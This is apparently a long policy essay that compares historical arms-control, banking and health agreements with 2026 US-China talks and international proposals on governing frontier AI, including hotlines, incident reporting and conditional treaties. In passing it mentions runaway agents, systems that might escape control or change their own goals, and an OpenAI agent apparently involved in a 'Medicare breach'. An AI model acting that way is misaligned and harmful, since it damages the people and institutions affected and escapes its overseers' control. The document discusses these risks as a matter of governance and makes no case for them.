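On the opening day, 12 November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegates by naming the ships he wanted to scrap. He offered 30 American ships, some still under construction, and asked Britain and Japan to give up more than 30 between them. The treaty of 6 February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each.

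Japan's admirals wanted 70% of the American total. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew Tokyo would settle for 60%, so Hughes held out for that figure. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which left Japan's smaller fleet fairly safe in its own waters.

The treaty had no inspectors, and they were hardly necessary because a battleship took years to build, in a yard that foreign naval attachés could usually watch, and was very hard to hide at sea. Members also agreed to tell one another when they began building a replacement ship and how large it would be.

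The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, however, and the three navies built cruisers up to the permitted 10,000 tons. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927, but a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited them for a few years. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and their faction gained influence. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Battleships were still as easy to count as they had been in 1922, but the Japanese government no longer thought it was better off with a limit.

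Frontier AI puts little of this fiscal pressure on governments because private companies pay for most of the training, so no finance ministry is pressing for an agreement. Training runs are also much harder to detect than battleships.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that ordinary inspection could not stop countries from secretly diverting nuclear material. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Truman, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June.

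Baruch added penalties for violators and proposed that no country be able to veto them in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons, destroy their existing ones within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban. He insisted on keeping the veto.

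The Soviet government objected to foreign inspectors in a closed country, and to sanctions decided by a Security Council in which the United States could usually count on a majority. The American head start made both disputes much harder to settle, because each side's proposed order of steps would have required one country to trust the other for years. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had learned to build a bomb, while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified period and the knowledge for good. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

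At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the United States tested two nuclear bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Quite possibly, neither government ever ranked joint restraint first. The Soviet case helps correct the payoff table above, where only the leader is reluctant. A country that is behind may also refuse to stop, because it expects to catch up and a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. Japan was behind in 1922 too, but the naval treaty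 let it keep a large fleet. Baruch's plan would have left the Soviet Union with no bombs and no experience of making them.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

The agreement that followed the Cuban missile crisis was much smaller. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments tried to avoid a war while exchanging messages that took hours to arrive. American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He announced the missiles' withdrawal over Moscow radio, partly to save time.

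Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It carried printed text, because a hurried conversation through interpreters could cause a misunderstanding. The leaders used it in earnest during the Middle East war of 1967.

A hotline doesn't require either side to give up a weapon or fall behind in a race. It makes sense even in the second table, because a country that expects to win still doesn't want to start a war by accident. That is probably why the two governments agreed on it so easily, and why the agreement is weak evidence of their willingness to accept limits. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that August, but talks on it had begun years before the crisis.

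The crisis also produced an unwritten bargain. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately promised the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, but refused to put the promise in writing. The missiles were gone by the following April. A spoken promise between rivals can therefore hold, at least when it is specific and the other side can see whether it has been kept.

### The American and Chinese talks

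American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, compares that agreement with the latest one. The 2024 promise required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

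President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. That month his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

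#### September in Washington

The next step came through trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced a "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. They had discussed AI before, but not under that mechanism. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue on the Sunday before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on an emergency hotline, and that he hoped to start discussing protocols on runaway agents and on hackers who work for no government, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

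After the summit, each government published a statement. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese text, which said the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to begin a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House statement was similar, but it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

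These September statements are the firmest commitments the two countries have made on frontier AI, but they set no limits. They also leave the channel largely undefined. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is much clearer about what a government must report.

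#### November in Shenzhen

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, citing CNBC, noted that he made no commitment to limit the technology.

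Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second rule is very different, because it might let a commander approve an operation once and leave every strike within it to software.

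VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting contained the military understanding. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz found no mention of limits on military systems in that account. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters.

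The leaders did put other matters in writing that day, in a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. The military understanding may still be sincere, though China has not publicly confirmed it in Bessent's terms. An unwritten promise can hold, as the one about the Turkish missiles did. But Soviet intelligence could find out whether those missiles had left Turkey, whereas an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

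#### The missing round

The two governments had confirmed a round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, separate from that month's Shenzhen meeting, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. By 5 December, neither government seems to have announced that the round took place or published a result. A 1 December Associated Press report on relations between the two countries, which ran as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, mentioned Shenzhen but no later AI talks. In September, Bessent had described the outcome on television soon after the session. A week of silence this time suggests that the round was postponed or produced little, though officials may simply have kept it private.

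玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from an account linked to Chinese state television, cited someone close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time was short in September and that specific questions would wait for November. The questions it listed were how to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control, and how to report incidents: which ones, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned round, Gilad Abiri argued that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

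Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. On 30 November, American agencies warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused the agencies of smearing the country.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump's public statements roughly match the second payoff table. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. A leader who believes this will treat a rival's proposal for restraint as a tactic, even if the proposal is good.

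Other American officials have given further reasons. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he also called for care with the technology. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which a system's goals do not match those of its operators.

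Trump told CBS that he did not object to guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States second to China. Bessent has said that the laboratories are responsible for their own agents and can slow down whenever they like. But AI executives, like the government, cite competition with China as their reason for hurrying, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

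The Chinese government has been less blunt. In September, a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the spokesperson replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, that the system should be fair, and that China would keep talking to the United States. This is an objection to two countries making the rules for everyone, and it leaves open whether China would slow down under rules it thought fair.

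Several Chinese advisers went further at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, rejecting the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had again called for on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, was the most direct, saying that development comes before everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that science and the market should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. But he favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report on the forum, *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

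These men advise the government but do not speak for it. Still, their view fits China's position. A freeze now would preserve the American lead, as Baruch's plan would have done with nuclear weapons. Washington also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### How much the talks amount to

Optimists see the hotline and working groups as a first step that both sides can build on. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack if runaway agents got into its infrastructure. He called the hotline "a step in the right direction". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working groups as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' friendship.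 According to the commentary that GCSP republished, states usually start with narrow, practical measures and build on them, and governments are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that escape control.

Rival powers can agree on the dangers and still rank the possible outcomes differently, as Washington and Moscow did in 1946, when both knew what an atomic bomb could do. The hotline agreement came before the test ban in 1963, but that doesn't show that a hotline leads to limits, because the test ban had a much longer history of its own.

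The sceptics have the stronger case on limits. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Leicht argued before the 2026 talks that no major AI power had an incentive to offer terms the others could accept, and that Washington would be interested only in bilateral deals. Events since then have largely supported his view, including the use of a trade mechanism to discuss AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. That confidence may make Trump open to a hotline while also convincing him that limits are unnecessary.

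Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, reject the premise that either country could win. They write that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, whereas competition in AI has no finish line, and a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival. A country that advances faster may also speed up its rival, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Believing in the race also leads each country to spend more, which the other sees as a threat and answers with more spending.

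If Arbel and Tokson are right, joint restraint is worth more to the American government than it thinks. But they concede that a few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, which they attribute to factories and tacit skill that are hard to copy. Frontier AI depends partly on those chip-making machines. They also accept that an AI able to improve itself could in principle give its owner a lasting advantage, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who moderated the Hong Kong forum, said that such self-improvement has already begun. Even a short lead could matter a great deal in a crisis.

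## Existing institutions and ready drafts

Before governments can discuss the terms of an agreement, they have to settle who takes part, who chairs, whether a majority can outvote a minority, and who writes the drafts. Each question can take months and gives a reluctant state a chance to delay. In an existing forum, these matters are already settled, and the experts know one another and have some idea whose figures to trust. The IAEA had these rules and working relationships in 1986, so it could start drafting conventions within three months of Chernobyl.

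Having a forum doesn't guarantee a fast agreement, though. Banking regulators and the World Health Organization (WHO) both existed before their crises. The regulators had new rules in about two years, whereas the WHO's members are still negotiating.

### Banking rules after 2008

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world stopped lending to one another. On 14 November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, held their first meeting, in Washington. Their finance ministers and central bank governors had met as the G20 since 1999, so the leaders used the existing membership list instead of negotiating a new one.

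G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in London on 2 April 2009 to look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate national regulators. It was largely the Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999, with more members and a wider mandate. It kept the forum's chairman, Mario Draghi, and its offices at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel.

The new rules for banks, known as Basel III, came from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors formed in 1974. The committee had already published common rules on bank capital in 1988 and 2004. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the older rules, a bank multiplied each loan by a weight for its riskiness, added up the results, and held capital equal to a percentage of the total. Basel III kept this method but raised the minimum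 for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2% to 4.5%, and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets now needed $7 billion of common equity to pay dividends freely, compared with the old minimum of $2 billion. The committee also added new rules, including a requirement that banks hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

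The committee published proposals in December 2009. Its governing body agreed the main figures on 12 September 2010, and the full text followed on 16 December, 25 months after the Washington summit and one month over the two-year standard for a fast agreement. Changing what banks did took much longer. Countries phased in the main requirements from 2013 to 2019, and the committee did not finish the last revisions until December 2017. Its standards need no ratification, but they have no legal force in a country until that country writes them into its own law.

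### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO had 194 member states, a large expert staff, and a constitution that let its assembly adopt treaties when its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the main text in May 2025, after leaving the most disputed part for an annex.

The annex covers how a country where an outbreak begins shares samples of the pathogen and its genetic sequence, and what it gets in return. Manufacturers, mostly in richer countries, need the samples and sequence to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. Many poorer countries waited months longer than rich ones for COVID-19 vaccines, and they want a guaranteed share of the products in return for what they provide. The main text sets a target that participating manufacturers make 20% of their output available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to specify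 who takes part, on what terms, and how anyone can enforce those terms.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two designs now under discussion, the African states' "federated model" and the European Union's "hybrid model". Both include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO and legally binding contracts with manufacturers. They differ on where samples and data should be kept and when a company that uses them begins to owe something in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that under the African model, the material stays in the country or region it came from, and a manufacturer gets access only after accepting a data agreement there and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged the view that companies may be able to get sequences elsewhere, but replied that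 this is not the same as lawful and traceable access.

Negotiators also disagree about how much of the contract to write in advance. More than 80 states proposed draft standard contracts in December 2025. The alternative is an annex that sets only minimum requirements and leaves the WHO to bargain with each company later. Even the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" remained unsettled after a session in September 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations at that session saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

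In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year to finalise the WHO pandemic agreement. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they claimed "significant progress" on access and benefits at a two-week session that ended on 13 November. They plan three more sessions, in January, February and March. Even if they meet their target of May 2027, the agreement will then need sixty ratifications to enter into force.

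### Why one forum was quicker than the other

The Basel Committee had members from about 27 countries and territories, compared with the WHO's 194 members. Its negotiators were supervisors who did similar jobs in different jurisdictions and had worked together for years. They were tightening rules that banks already followed, and writing a standard rather than a treaty. The countries with the biggest banks had nearly all suffered from the crisis, and each wanted its rivals' banks to hold more capital too. The pandemic talks had none of these advantages. They also had to settle who should give what to whom, which was their hardest question and one that more technical expertise can't resolve. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, left the talks in January 2025.

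The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but another WHO negotiation gives a hint. During the treaty talks, the same members also amended the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on reporting outbreaks. They set up a working group in 2022 and adopted the amendments in June 2024, which entered into force in September 2025. This was not quick, but it was much faster than the treaty, even though the members and staff were the same. Revising an accepted text seems to save more time than negotiating within an existing institution.

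### Where governments could negotiate on AI

Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023. The United States, China and the European Union all signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. China and India accepted the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to. New Delhi hosted the next summit a year later. The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host chooses its own theme, so little besides the list of participants carries over from one summit to the next.

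The Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years to negotiate. Its signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but not China. It obliges members to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". It doesn't apply to national defence, and members may exempt activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore comply fully while doing very little about the dangers that prompted this year's calls for an agreement.

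The United Nations has two newer bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every member state can discuss it. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over American opposition. In September, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Secretary-General António Guterres later noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. Their inexperience is a good reason to hold such a meeting, but it also suggests that the participants are far from agreeing on a text.

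*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the UN forum was advancing despite this divide, and that company leaders now had seats at these meetings. In July 2025, China became the first major power to call formally for a dedicated international AI organisation, according to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog.

The UN's longest effort in this field, on autonomous weapons, is discouraging. Interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, the researcher Renata Dwan recalls that a UN expert's report raised the question of these weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, as early as 2013. Formal talks in Geneva have worked by consensus for years, so any participant can block a result. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, states merely extended the talks to 2028. Dwan also says that rich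 and poor countries see different dangers in AI, so they may not be discussing the same problem even when they meet.

### The three calls of autumn 2026

#### Control of frontier models

On 22 September the Dutch government published a call, led by Norway and Finland, for control of frontier AI models. The European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it, including Germany's chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

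The call asks companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. It says testing should be mandatory. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trustworthy evaluation. It also asks UN members to build on what exists and consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

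The call is fairly demanding, and the governments that would have to carry out most of it have not signed. By November its signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. More signatories would matter if they included a country where companies train frontier models. The Basel Committee managed with fewer members because they included the countries whose banks could bring down banks elsewhere.

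#### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, got several companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Security as well. The call came out of his meeting on 9 November with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the call.

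Developers promise to publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limits and risks, to let independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways to shut them down. Developers and governments will work towards a common evaluation method that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They will put non-sensitive results in a public repository in a standard format. Governments promise to protect whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm in other countries. The signatories will also study whether to create a special mechanism for cooperation.

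The French communiqué set no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed at the time that states might supervise models in different ways. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX. Bessent attended the meeting, but that doesn't mean the United States signed. Press accounts of the meeting list no Chinese participant.

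#### Bridgetown

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. They had planned no negotiated outcome, but at the close Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models (Noroeste, *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had described it beforehand as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation.

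The Bridgetown call has no list of supporting states, and it is still unclear who will formally support it. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, although the organisers had expected an American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline.

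Some of the summit resembled the pandemic talks. Guterres wants a fund of about $3 billion to help countries build AI capacity, but the hosts' declaration named no donors. Gill pointed out that rich countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Mottley wanted a developer to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and wanted buyers to have the right to switch off what they had bought. These requests are fair, and a country can hardly report an incident it can't detect. But if governments wait for an agreement on money before they create a duty to report incidents, that duty might take about as long as the pathogen annex.

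| | Control of frontier models | Paris Call | Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 22 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Support by late November | 32 states and the European Commission | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | The UN secretary-general and Barbados |
| What it would create | Possibly a new international body | A common evaluation method and a public repository | A non-binding framework within a year |
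| Powers to enforce it | The new body might verify compliance | None | Independent oversight, with no details yet |

#### A return to the G20

The G20 includes all six large powers missing from the September call. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use the year to broker a global AI agreement. Of the available routes, this looks most like the approach that worked after 2008, because leaders could set the aim and leave the details to an expert body.

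The Paris Call proposes using the network of national AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, as the expert body. The network is the obvious candidate, but it is much weaker than the Basel Committee was, because China was not a founding member, the institutes have no twenty-year-old rulebook to tighten, and most of them have no power over the companies whose models they test. Most importantly, the G20 works by consensus, and in 2008 it was the American president who convened the leaders.

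### The drafts on the shelf

Researchers outside government have meanwhile written a good deal of treaty language. One option is a framework convention, and Villalobos and Maas (2024) complained in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that few proposals for AI had considered such treaty designs. Other texts set limits directly, such as If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would stop the development of superintelligence.

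#### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose something between the two. Their treaty would place any model above a compute threshold under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft, and how the developer makes decisions. An international network of safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

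The treaty is conditional: a government that joins accepts oversight now, but agrees to pause only if the evidence calls for it. Governments that disagree about how close the danger is can therefore both sign, one expecting never to pause and the other expecting to pause soon. In terms of the payoff tables above, the treaty requires a smaller unconditional sacrifice from a confident leader than a freeze would, though the leader must still let foreigners help decide when to stop.

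The compute threshold is one of two parts of the design that need a lot more work. Proposals for international agreements have put it from 10²¹ operations (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold range. A draft by Tolga Bilge would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Leading developers had passed that figure by 2025, so a government that signed the draft today would be banning models its citizens already use. A prepared text would stay usable longer if it left the number blank and included a procedure for setting it.

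The other is the finding of unacceptable risk. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests starting with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can do dangerous work with a model's help, and designing practical tests from there. Miotti and Wasil would have developers prove that their models are safe.

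Governments would want to know which of these two approaches they were signing, because the choice matters more than most of the drafting. An inconclusive result would let development continue if the institutes must prove danger, but would stop it if the developer must prove safety. Since nobody can yet prove safety, the second approach might start the "conditional" pause as soon as the treaty took effect.

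#### Legal routes without a new treaty

International lawyers can publish statements on how existing law applies without waiting for a negotiation. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from heads of AI companies demand urgent legal efforts to regulate the technology internationally. During the COVID-19 pandemic, official groups working on rules for cyber operations "were all stalemated", as Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, puts it in Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. He and other experts therefore published statements, each with more than 100 signatories, on how existing international law protects hospitals, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations. The group, called the Oxford Process, plans to take up AI.

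Such statements bind nobody, but they can make an existing duty harder to deny. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Australia could try to apply that principle to the Medicare breach, but the argument might fail because the American government may not have known what OpenAI's agent was doing. This is another reason to require companies to report incidents to their governments.

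The UN Security Council can go further and bind every member state at once. In September 2003 President Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the following April it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws keeping such weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The process took seven months and required no ratifications. A resolution on AI and non-state groups would fit what Bessent has said he wants to discuss with China. The United States and China could each veto it, so this route is fast only if they agree first.

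### Whether drafts matter without political will

The case against preparing more drafts is that there are already enough. Browne (2026) argued in *China's maritime playbook for AI* that China would see a deal to limit powerful models as containment, and that there is "no prospect" of one. More drafting would not have changed the IAEA board's mind after Three Mile Island, either. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026) thinks that comprehensive rules could take years even if states eventually agree, and that emergency measures such as the hotline may be the most they can agree on for now.

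The online essay *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* takes the opposite approach, defending a treaty against people who complain that its technical terms are unclear. It argues that countries never begin with the details settled, that the details follow if countries largely share clear goals, and that nobody yet knows what Washington or Beijing would refuse if the other offered enough in return. The essay may well be right about whether a treaty is possible, but it is too optimistic about how long one takes. The WHO's members have professed a shared goal since 2021 and still can't agree on which pathogens the annex covers. The argument also weakens the case for drafting early, because details that follow easily from shared goals can wait until governments share those goals.

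However, political will can arrive faster than a treaty can be drafted. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a crisis or a sudden jump in capabilities might turn states towards binding law. The IAEA's board came to support binding rules within a month of Chernobyl, and the drafters could then draw on the agency's existing guidelines. Paying a few lawyers and engineers to prepare a draft in advance is a small expense if it avoids a year's delay at such a moment. A draft is therefore worth writing even if, as the objection suggests, it is unlikely to persuade anyone.

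Whether a draft is worth writing depends partly on who writes it and what it would require of governments. The IAEA's staff and national experts wrote its guidelines, so governments had already been involved. A treaty drafted by campaigners would start without that standing, and a complete ban on superintelligence would require a concession that both the United States and China currently refuse to make. Chinese negotiators reportedly saved more modest questions, about incident reporting, for November. American and Chinese specialists could work out answers to these now, well before either leader is ready to sign anything.

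## Commercial interests and trade pressure

Companies that expect to lose money under an agreement can often persuade their own governments to reject it, however good the draft. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best-known case in which the main producers of the restricted chemicals went from opposing an agreement to supporting it. Its trade rules also put pressure on governments by making it expensive for a country to stay out.

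### The Montreal Protocol

#### A hypothesis and a decade of resistance

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that chemists developed in 1928 to replace poisonous and flammable refrigerants. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so companies could safely use them in refrigerators, and later in air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and that ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancers and cataracts.

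For the next ten years scientists could not confirm the ozone loss by measurement, and CFC producers used the uncertainty to argue against regulation. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called the hypothesis unproven, though it promised in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1980 American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against further rules. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes at about the same time, because nobody would pay more for them without new rules.

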